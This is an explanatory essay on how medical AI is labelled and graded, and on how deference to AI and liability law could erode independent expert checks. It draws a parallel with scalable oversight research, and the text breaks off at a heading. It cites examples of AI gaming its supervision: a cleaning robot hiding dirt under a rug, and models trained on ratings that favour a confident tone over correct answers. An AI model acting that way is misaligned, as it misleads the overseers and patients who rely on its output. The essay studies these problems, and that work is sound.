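# When experts can no longer check the AI: lost human ground truth and the problem of scalable oversight

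## Labels, reference standards and the problem of supervising stronger systems

An AI system that reads X-rays or reviews contracts has usually learned the task from human professionals. Its developers collect cases that professionals have already judged, train the system to give the same answers, and then compare its answers on new cases with those of other professionals. This method depends on the professionals being right most of the time and reaching their answers on their own. But a system may become better at the task than the people who grade it, and people who work beside a good system every day may stop forming their own opinions. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at the task.

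Much of the vocabulary comes from medical testing and machine learning. A *label* is the answer attached to a case in the data that developers use to train or test a system, such as "pleural effusion: present" (fluid around the lung) for an X-ray. *Ground truth* is the answer they treat as correct, which may be wrong. A *reference standard* is the procedure that supplies the ground truth in a study, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) traces "ground truth" to meteorology, where it means an observation made on the ground instead of by remote sensing. It advises authors to write "reference standard" because "ground truth" suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the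 reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and keeps "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. Few reference standards are free of errors. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that with an imperfect standard, a study can only establish how well the test agrees with it.

### One chest X-ray, from image to test score

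For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, together with the reports radiologists had written for the treating doctors. Nobody could reread all those images, so the team wrote a program that searched the summary section of each report for 14 observations. If a report mentioned "moderate bilateral effusions", the program recorded a 1 for pleural effusion. It recorded a 0 for a plain denial and "uncertain" for a hedge such as "may represent".

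Next comes training. A neural network takes in the image and puts out a probability *p* for each observation. The training procedure compares *p* with the label *y* by means of a loss, a number that is larger the worse the match:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The procedure adjusts the network over many thousands of images to reduce the average loss. Only the label *y* determines which answer counts as right in this calculation. If the radiologist overlooked a small effusion and reported that there was none, *y* is 0, and the network's loss increases as its output approaches 1, the correct answer.

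How the hedges are counted also affects the results. For consolidation, an airspace of the lung filled with fluid or other material, uncertain labels were almost twice as common as positive ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting every hedge as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, while counting every hedge as negative gave 0.811. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists usually wrote "possible atelectasis" to name the most likely finding.

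For the final test, eight radiologists independently read 500 further studies. The majority vote of five of them became the ground truth, and the other three were compared with the model. On enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion, the model did better than each of the three, but not better than their majority vote. On atelectasis, all three did better than the model. The comparison was somewhat artificial, since neither the radiologists nor the model had the patient's history. The team also ran no test of statistical significance.

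Radiologists' answers therefore served both to train the model and to grade it. Errors in the training labels make the model worse, but errors in the grading labels make its score wrong, which is harder to notice. If both sets of labels share the same systematic error, the model learns the error and the grading counts it as correct.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, by Fytas, Selby and colleagues at Cambridge (2026), shows how much the grading labels matter. Two radiologists labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Of the 165 X-rays labelled positive for atelectasis from the image, 123 were not labelled positive from the report. The reverse happened with consolidation, where 93 of the 148 cases labelled positive from the report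 were not labelled positive from the image. These differences arise partly because a radiologist writing a report knows why the patient came in. The team then ranked a range of AI models by each set of labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was about 0.21 among image-and-text models that the team had trained further on local data, so the choice of labels largely determined which of those models looked best.

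### Where ground truth comes from

All the ground truth in the chest X-ray example is expert opinion, and much professional work has no other source of ground truth. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts label each sentence in AI-written answers to questions about American contract and evidence law as correct or flawed. They excluded sentences for which neither label had a majority.

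The answer can also come from a later event or a separate measurement. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up scans, a different kind of imaging, and clinical outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns. Such a result can contradict every expert who read the original image, but it may take years to arrive and has its own errors. In endometriosis, where tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, doctors have long treated surgery, with or without microscopy, as the standard, yet *The problem with the ‘truth’* warns that both have known limitations. Measurements can also depend on opinion, since a pathologist still has to interpret the biopsy.

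In a few fields, a computer can check work by applying a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote over 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check is valid even if no mathematician follows the argument. People still have to choose the rule, however. Somebody must state the theorem correctly, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input that nobody thought to try. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether a faint shadow is pneumonia or whether a contract clause is prudent.

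### What happens when the experts disagree

Raw agreement between experts is misleadingly high when most cases are normal. Two readers who each called 90% of X-rays normal at random would agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two readers with the same 90% rate agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be 0.5. When the two Cambridge radiologists read images, they reached a kappa of 0.67 for pleural effusion and only 0.15 for atelectasis, on a version of the measure that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. They agreed much more closely on what colleagues' reports said, scoring between 0.80 and 0.94 on the four findings that Fytas and colleagues studied most closely.

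The usual remedy is a panel. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a panel helps. Six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, in two panels of three that had no contact with each other. The panels then used *adjudication*, which resolves disagreements through discussion or a further reader. In this study, the readers saw one another's labels and comments online, without names, so that nobody could defer to seniority. The table shows the agreement between one reader from each panel, and then between the two panels under three ways of combining opinions. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

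| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

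The reasons the readers disagreed explain this pattern. With fractures, some readers had missed one and accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out, so it works well to count a fracture as present if any one reader sees it. With fluid in the lungs, the readers saw the same faint signs but had different thresholds for reporting it. With opacities, they agreed that something was there but disagreed about what it was. Discussion sometimes brought in real evidence, as when a lone dissenter measured the heart against the chest and convinced the other two readers. But the two panels discussed one suspected pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so the single label that adjudication gives each case can still be wrong.

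Some teams vote instead of adjudicating. For *Ran Score* (2026), a method of scoring AI-written radiology reports, six radiologists labelled 450 reports separately, and a label stood if at least four agreed. Nobody had a casting vote, which keeps a persuasive or senior radiologist from swaying the result. Readers of a study need to know which procedure it used. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a systematic review, found that 13 of 16 guideline publications require authors to describe the reference standard or how people made the labels.

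### Scalable oversight

Panels help when some of the experts can recognise the right answer. Alignment researchers began with a different problem, a lack of time to check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the designers train the robot on a signal that is quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot then does as well by pushing the mess under the rug as by removing it. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight and asked how to get good behaviour out of a few time-consuming inspections and many quick ones. They assumed that the owner, given the time, could tell a clean office from a dirty one.

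Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption. On their definition, which later research has largely followed, scalable oversight is the ability to give a model reliable supervision, as labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Their illustration is medical. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked material. Could a group of people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook? Extra hours would not be enough for them, because they lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. (Bowman and colleagues also proposed experiments in which real experts check such a group's results afterwards.)

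The difficulty is greatest in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common way of refining language models. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The facts affect this process only through the raters' judgements. Suppose one of two answers about a drug overlooks a dangerous interaction. If the raters do not know about the interaction, they choose on tone or clarity, and the correct answer has no advantage on average. If the faulty answer reads more smoothly, training pushes the model towards it. The model may well have learned about the interaction in earlier training, but these ratings do not favour answers that mention it.

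Recchia and colleagues observe that even specialists in the field often find it difficult to check an AI's solution. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the practical question of what an overseer should do when a system trained by one of these methods appears to be misbehaving. The system may be wrong, or it may have detected something that the overseer missed.

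### Competence and independence

To serve as a check on an AI system, a label needs two properties. The first is *competence*, meaning that the person or procedure that produced it usually gets the right answer. The second is *independence*, meaning that the AI's answer did not influence it. Medical researchers have long examined the two separately. Reviewers who judge the quality of diagnostic studies have used the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011), now replaced by *QUADAS-3* (2026). On the *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, they record whether the reference standard is "likely to correctly classify the target condition" and, separately, whether those who interpreted it did so without knowing the result of the test under study.

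An *independent label* comes from someone who has not seen the AI's answer, on a case where that answer did not affect the patient's care. Researchers can meet the first condition by completing the labels before running the models, as local teams did for the hospital cases in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025). The second condition is easier to overlook. A doctor who never sees the AI's output may still order a scan only because the system moved that patient up the queue, and the scan then shapes the diagnosis.

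A reader can have either independence or competence without the other. A medical student reading X-rays alone is independent but not very competent. A consultant who can already see the AI's answer is competent, but may defer to it, adopting that answer in place of their own judgment. If the system is right more often than the consultant, this *deference* makes the labels more accurate. But the labels are still useless for finding the system's mistakes, because wherever the consultant has deferred, the label contains the same mistake. Agreement statistics don't reveal this problem. Two readers who both adopt the AI's answers always agree with each other, so their kappa is 1, and a panel of such readers has no disagreements to adjudicate.

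## How liability law could remove independent labels, and the parallel with AI oversight

Doctors may defer to an AI system because they are short of time, because it is usually right, or because they fear a lawsuit. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that American malpractice law could push hospitals into relying on a superior diagnostic system until hardly anyone was left who could check it. Their forecast assumes that some future system will beat human diagnosticians by a statistically significant margin, with fewer false alarms or fewer missed diseases and no increase in the other kind of error. It also assumes that the system will replace a specialist who works away from the patient, such as a radiologist, while the patient still sees a treating doctor.

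### From a better system to a shortage of experts

The argument starts with the *standard of care*, the level of skill that the law expects of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. A doctor who injures a patient by falling below this standard is liable for malpractice. New technology can raise the standard even before most of a profession has adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled that it was negligent to send a tugboat along the Atlantic coast without a working radio for storm warnings, even though tugboats did not generally carry one.

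American courts were slower to apply this reasoning to doctors, who could usually defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors did. According to Froomkin and colleagues, that defence weakened from the 1970s, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of what was customary. X-rays show how fast the standard can change. In 1910 a Washington State court declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as negligence in itself, but by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish a case of negligence. An AI system should spread faster than X-ray machines did, because a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere and needs little new equipment. Once there was clear evidence that the AI was better, insurers and hospitals would insist on using it.

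Courts can also impose a technology too early. Initial studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding against doctors who had used it improperly or not at all. A legal duty can therefore outlast the evidence for it, and in this case people discovered the problem only because researchers kept studying the outcomes.

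At first a doctor and an AI system together would probably do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes, and the law would then require hospitals to use both. But if the system improves until it does as well alone as with a doctor, there is no longer a legal reason to require the doctor. A doctor who overrides it and is wrong has to explain to a court why they rejected the answer that was more likely to be right. Froomkin and colleagues call this "a terrible malpractice risk". A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from the system has at least met the standard of care, unless the diagnosis was so absurd that any competent doctor would have noticed.

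Deferring to the system can make sense for each doctor and still remove the independent check on the system. Suppose that the system is right in 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and the doctor in 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 14 of every 100 cases, and on average the system will be right in 9.5 of those and the doctor in 4.5. A doctor who always defers therefore raises their accuracy from 90% to 95%, and is legally safer too. But the doctor's own readings would have contradicted the system in 4.5 of its 5 errors, and if the doctor always defers, the records will show none of those disagreements.

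Hospitals would also have a financial reason to replace radiologists. The median American radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015, and a hospital that adds an AI system saves money only if it employs fewer radiologists. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to keep some of them as reviewers at first and to give each one more and more cases, until they can catch only gross errors. The reviewers would still be legally responsible for everything they approved. Eventually they would rebel, or the cost of insuring them would cancel out the savings, or the system would become reliable enough for hospitals to do without them.

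Students would then avoid the specialty, and training programmes would shrink. The evidence for this step was mixed even in 2019. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of displacement by AI discouraged many students from considering radiology. In the United States, however, the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–2018 was the highest since 2010. This step depends more than any other in the argument on guesswork about how people will respond.

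If it does happen, old diagnoses would survive in databases and a few specialists would remain, but hardly anyone would add new human diagnoses with known outcomes to use as labels. Froomkin and colleagues call it a *diagnostic monoculture* when medicine and the law have both standardised on one mechanised approach to diagnosis in a subspecialty. Human specialists have biases too, but they can criticise one another, as the radiologists on the adjudication panels did. In a monoculture, a systematic error could last much longer because no second group of diagnosticians would produce different answers. This is why Froomkin and colleagues want the standard of care itself to require meaningful human participation.

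### If AI only makes the diagnosis

Froomkin and colleagues then consider two scenarios. In the first, AI takes over diagnosis while human doctors still choose the treatment. This becomes a problem when the system needs new training data, for example because a new scanner produces sharper images, which is their main example. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour on the old images will probably recognise it on the new ones, and may notice things that were invisible before. A system trained only on the old images cannot be relied on to do the same, so its developers need new labelled images. Specialists would normally label these, but by then specialists are scarce. The same difficulty arises if developers want the system to find smaller tumours earlier, or if understanding of the disease changes and somebody has to grade the old images again.

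Froomkin and colleagues say that an old machine-learning system can sometimes train a new one, provided there is a link between the old kind of data and the new kind. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph the same mole with the old camera and the new one, then use the old system's diagnosis of the old photograph as the label for the new photograph. This costs little and harms nobody. With MRI, it would mean paying for a second scan for a great many patients. With X-rays and CT scans, it would also expose them to more radiation, and the patients who agreed to this would have to be representative of everyone else.

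This objection is too strong where the new scanner differs only in resolution, because engineers could shrink each sharp image to the old size and run the old system on the copy, with no second scan. That does not help if the new machine records a different kind of information. Both methods also have a more basic problem. If the sharper scanner shows a very small tumour that the old images blurred, the old system labels the case "no tumour", and training then penalises the new system for finding it. The new system can learn to match the old one, but the labels contain no information about what the better scanner has made visible.

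The developers also cannot avoid labels by training on raw images. Froomkin and colleagues accept that unlabelled data is useful for an early stage of training, but some labelled data is still necessary to specify what the system should look for. The developers would also need labels to show that the new system was at least as good as its predecessor. They could instead wait to see which patients developed tumours, but that would be laborious and might take years.

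### If AI also chooses the treatment

In the second scenario, AI also chooses the treatment, so its decisions affect which outcomes anyone can observe. If the system always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, nobody collects new data on how radiation would have worked. If 60% of patients survive with the drug and 70% would have survived with radiation, treating another 10,000 patients with the drug makes the 60% estimate more precise but provides no evidence about radiation. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that human doctors have a similar problem, since ethics limits the use of control groups in deadly diseases. But doctors vary in what they prescribe, and some of that variation is informative. They can also change their goals, for example by giving more weight to a side effect that patients find hard to bear, whereas the system is optimized for whatever measure of success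 its designers chose.

A diagnostic system has no rule that determines when it is wrong, so it can learn from its mistakes only if people identify them, and they may find out late. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, became extremely strong at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, because the rules of Go determine who has won. If a surgeon operates and finds no tumour, the false alarm is obvious within days, but a missed tumour may take years to appear. A false alarm can also stay hidden if the patient is given chemotherapy instead of surgery, because no cancer appears afterwards and doctors credit the treatment.

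Froomkin and colleagues argue that if developers retrain a system on data it has shaped, nobody could be confident that its diagnoses were still as good as when doctors first came to prefer them. This claim is more about evidence than performance. They do not say that retraining must make the system worse, and patients could still be receiving excellent care. They see a larger risk that the system would stop improving and reinforce its early decisions when another path would have been better.

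### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong was not convinced. In a 2018 comment on a draft, written for the think tank Equitable Growth, he pointed out that a diagnosis assigns a patient to a category that humans defined. Doctors also judge afterwards whether the diagnosis was correct, so he thought nobody could take them out of the loop. He thought the real problems were still far off and would begin when a system recommended a treatment because similar patients had done better on it, but could not explain why.

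In the first scenario, the objection works well for some errors. A surgeon who finds no tumour does not need a radiologist's skill to see that the scan reading was wrong, and a pathologist who examines the tissue adds another check without having read the scan. But the objection assumes that a doctor looks again and is able to judge. When the system calls a scan clear, the patient goes home and usually nobody reviews the case. If the patient falls ill three years later, a radiologist has to go back to the original image and decide whether the tumour was already visible, and in this scenario few people have learned to do that. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to take over pathology too. People may still have formal authority over what counts as lung cancer after they have lost the ability to recognise an early case.

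In the second scenario, DeLong largely concedes the point but attributes the problem to the missing explanation. Froomkin and colleagues also worry about systems that nobody can explain, but their drug example would be just as troubling if the system gave its reasons, because there would still be no group of patients who received the other treatment. With such a group, a hospital could learn that even an unexplained recommendation was sound by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. DeLong's objection therefore narrows the argument. The loss of specialists matters much less where an event reveals the truth and somebody looks for it, and it matters most for missed disease and for treatments that nobody tries.

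### How far the law has moved

The argument depends on courts treating AI as part of the standard of care, and lawyers have moved some way towards that since 2019. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harms from AI. Its central conclusion, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026), is that existing English law can generally deal with such harms. The taskforce also found that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. *AI and liability*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who uses or fails to use AI to review scans.

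The taskforce's test, which Legal Futures quotes, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. The answer will depend on expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies. An AI's statistical superiority would be relevant to the expert evidence but would not decide the case by itself. The taskforce's statement is not binding law, although the taskforce says that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that a patient would also have to show that the failure to use AI caused the injury. The firm stresses that clinicians must still exercise their own professional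 judgment.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines whether English law requires doctors to use AI systems and whether it requires them to follow the systems' answers. It concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. According to Berz, a duty to use a system can arise only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits. A duty to follow a particular answer also requires that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave it.

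Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues and rejects the inference that doctors are legally required to use a system because its statistics are better. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in a given case, and good average results can hide poor results for patients with rare conditions or from minorities that the training data under-represents. Following a system blindly, against clear clinical signs, may itself be negligent. These are good reasons for courts to go slowly, but Berz accepts that once a system is endorsed and transparent enough, doctors will ordinarily have to use it or explain why they did not, and that the endorsement may in time become ordinary professional custom. "Mere unease" will not be enough, and the doctor will need evidence, such as proof of systematic bias in the training data or of a mismatch with their own patients. Much of that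 evidence has to come from people who have checked the system independently, so it becomes harder to find as more doctors comply.

Legal incentives in the United States point both ways. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in May 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, which moves away from strict reliance on customary practice. That makes the first step in Froomkin and colleagues' argument more likely. But where custom still protects doctors, they have the opposite incentive. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes researchers who concluded that the safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. On that view, doctors have a legal incentive to disregard AI in the cases where it would improve on usual care.

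Recent commentators mostly expect a duty to use AI but do not think it has arrived. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, the economist Anton Korinek says AI is moving towards a professional standard of care but is "not quite there yet", because becoming one would require common evidence of superiority, professional guidelines and validated standards. The law professor Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI "could eventually redefine" the standard. For now, according to AJMC (2026), American malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides that responsibility between the doctor and the system in all cases.

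Even a duty to use AI could reduce the supply of independent labels. A doctor who has to consult the system, but is free to disagree with it, may see its answer before writing down a diagnosis. The diagnosis is then no longer an independent label, even if the doctor overrules the system. To keep it independent, the doctor would have to record an opinion before seeing the system's answer, which Berz's conditions do not require. Berz wants doctors to document how they accepted, modified or set aside the system's output. These notes would at least help developers identify the diagnoses that AI had influenced, if hospitals kept them long enough. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while a missed tumour can take years to become apparent.

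### The comparison with scalable oversight

The situation Froomkin and colleagues describe in hospitals and malpractice law closely resembles the problem of scalable oversight. The table compares the diagnostic system, once specialists rely on it, with a language model that its developers refine using human ratings.

| Element | Diagnostic AI | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Doctors who seldom read a case unaided, or never learned to | Raters who know less about the task than the model does |
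| Stronger system | A classifier that beats specialists at a narrow diagnosis | A general model that beats its raters at many tasks |
| Training signal | Diagnoses in medical records, many of which repeat the system's own answers | Ratings of the model's answers by people who may miss the errors |
| Test signal | New expert labels, if independent experts remain, and later outcomes | Further ratings, automatic checks for some tasks, and expert review where experts exist |

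The two cases are most alike in the signal used to test the system. Agreement from doctors who always defer would look the same whether the system was improving or had stopped improving years before. So would high ratings from people who cannot spot a false medical claim. Froomkin and colleagues conclude only that nobody could be confident in the system, and that conclusion applies to both cases.

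In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers start practising on "narrowly superhuman" models, which have the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. The leading example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020. GPT-3 had processed a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it could easily answer a question about an illness by imitating a random internet user. The problem was how people less capable than the model at medicine could get its best advice and recognize it as the best it could give.

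Cotra set aside tasks where success can be measured exactly and automatically, giving AlphaGo Zero as an example, as Froomkin and colleagues did. Its moves may be too good for even top players to recognise as good, but the result of the game is enough to train it. Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, where people cannot write down a rule for success.

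To make progress measurable, Cotra suggested *sandwiching*, which uses a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to train the model, with help from other AI systems, explanations, or splitting the task into smaller parts. The more capable group takes no part in the training, but judges the results afterwards to check whether the method worked. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a model to translate into French as well as if bilingual speakers had trained it. Bowman and colleagues later proposed experiments with the same design, in which medical experts check a lay group's results.

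An early critic doubted that anyone would solve scalable oversight in general without a conceptual advance, because people have faced the same problem with hired experts for centuries. Even with a good lawyer, a business owner who knows no law usually gets a worse contract than an owner who does, because the lawyer does not fully know what the owner wants and the owner cannot judge what the lawyer has written. The critic also warned that if researchers measured success only by human feedback, they would get answers that looked good to people without being good.

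Sandwiching needs a group more capable than the model, and medicine still has experienced specialists who can judge what a model and a group of lay people produce together. This makes medicine a useful place to test oversight methods while those specialists remain. In the future that Froomkin and colleagues fear, the specialists would be gone, and nobody could tell whether a method had worked. Researchers would be in that position from the start with a model that outperforms every human expert.

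The two cases also differ, because specialists who first adopt a diagnostic system can read the scans themselves. They defer because of legal risk, lack of time or trust in the system. A hospital or legislature can change some of those incentives, for instance by paying specialists to read a share of cases unaided. Such a rule would not help raters who never had the knowledge to judge an answer. The difference shrinks as older specialists retire, because a trainee who has always worked with the system's answer on the screen may have no independent skill to return to, though how much skill doctors lose has to be measured.

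In medicine, later events also often reveal the truth, regardless of anyone's opinion. A patient recovers or dies, or a tumour grows until nobody could miss it. Many language model tasks have no comparable event. If a model summarises a long report and leaves out an important qualification, nothing may ever reveal the omission.

Finally, a diagnostic classifier is not usually trained to please its grader. If the doctor wrote the label without seeing the classifier's output, the classifier cannot gain by being persuasive. But chatbot raters read the answers before scoring them, so training can reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Cotra regarded image classifiers as less useful for this research than generative models, partly because people can usually train classifiers on existing labels.

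This last difference comes from the method of training, so it does not protect medicine as a whole. A hospital that chose between classifiers by how often its doctors accepted their answers would already be selecting for agreement as well as accuracy. If it replaced its classifier with a chatbot trained on doctors' ratings that explains each diagnosis in fluent prose, its doctors would be checking explanations that training had made more convincing to doctors.

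## Studies in which AI outperforms professionals, and what they counted as correct

Froomkin and colleagues' forecast begins with a diagnostic system that has proved better than doctors. Proving this requires knowing the right answers, and if doctors supply them, it is hard to see how the system could ever beat doctors. Researchers usually solve this problem by giving the graders more information than the system or the doctors being tested had. A doctor who has read a patient's whole record, including the biopsy that settled the question a week later, can grade a guess made in the first ten minutes without being a better diagnostician than the system. When no later finding settles the question, researchers have experts write or apply a marking scheme, so the score measures how closely an answer matches those experts' idea of a good one.

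### A chatbot that outscored the doctors using it

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, three times each, and its median score was 92%, so the doctors who had GPT-4 would probably have scored higher by copying its answers.

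The cases described real patients and had never been released to the public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and the marking scheme in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They explain that only the final diagnosis, worth two of the 19 points, had a predefined correct answer. The graders awarded the other 17 points by their own judgement of what was plausible or correct, with sample answers as a guide. GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect either better medical judgement or just fuller lists.

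*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ, 2026) points out that results like this one contradict an old assumption in medical computing, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation and was too small to rule out a modest benefit from GPT-4.

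Everett and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the doctors and the model worked together. In a trial with 70 clinicians, they instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted it averaged 82%, up from 75% for their original answers. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Its scores were not significantly different from those of the clinicians who used it, but GPT-4 alone gave only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a real gap of several points.

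The new arrangement seems to have removed most of the shortfall that Goh and colleagues had found, although these clinicians were also more used to AI tools. The clinicians still showed no sign of outperforming the model working alone. When clinicians answered first and then consulted the model, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### Emergency patients, marked with hindsight

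*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports six experiments, one of which used the records of 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team gave o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, and two experienced physicians the same text, which was what was available at three moments in each patient's care. The model and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses, and a list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

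| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

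*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how two other physicians determined the correct diagnosis in hindsight. Each read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, and the two then settled their disagreements in person. They also scored all the lists, after software had put them into a uniform style. For most lists, they could not tell whether a person or a model had written them.

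Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication was not working. The model correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. A grader who already knows how such a case ended can mark the answer without exceptional skill.

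These labels were independent of o1, which played no part in the patients' care. But even with the final diagnosis known, the two graders had to judge how close each near miss was, and they gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 5, to only 54% of the lists. Doctors had also written the records, so if they never found a patient's disease, the final diagnosis was wrong and a correct suggestion from o1 would have counted as an error. From the second stage onwards, the text given to o1 and the two physicians it was compared with included the treating doctors' reasoning, so all three were partly building on those doctors' work.

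Outside experts praised the study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but several qualified its conclusion. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed that o1 gave second opinions based on text and did not manage any patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticised the paper for not analysing where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms, and readers could not tell this from the average.

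### Difficult cases with a published answer

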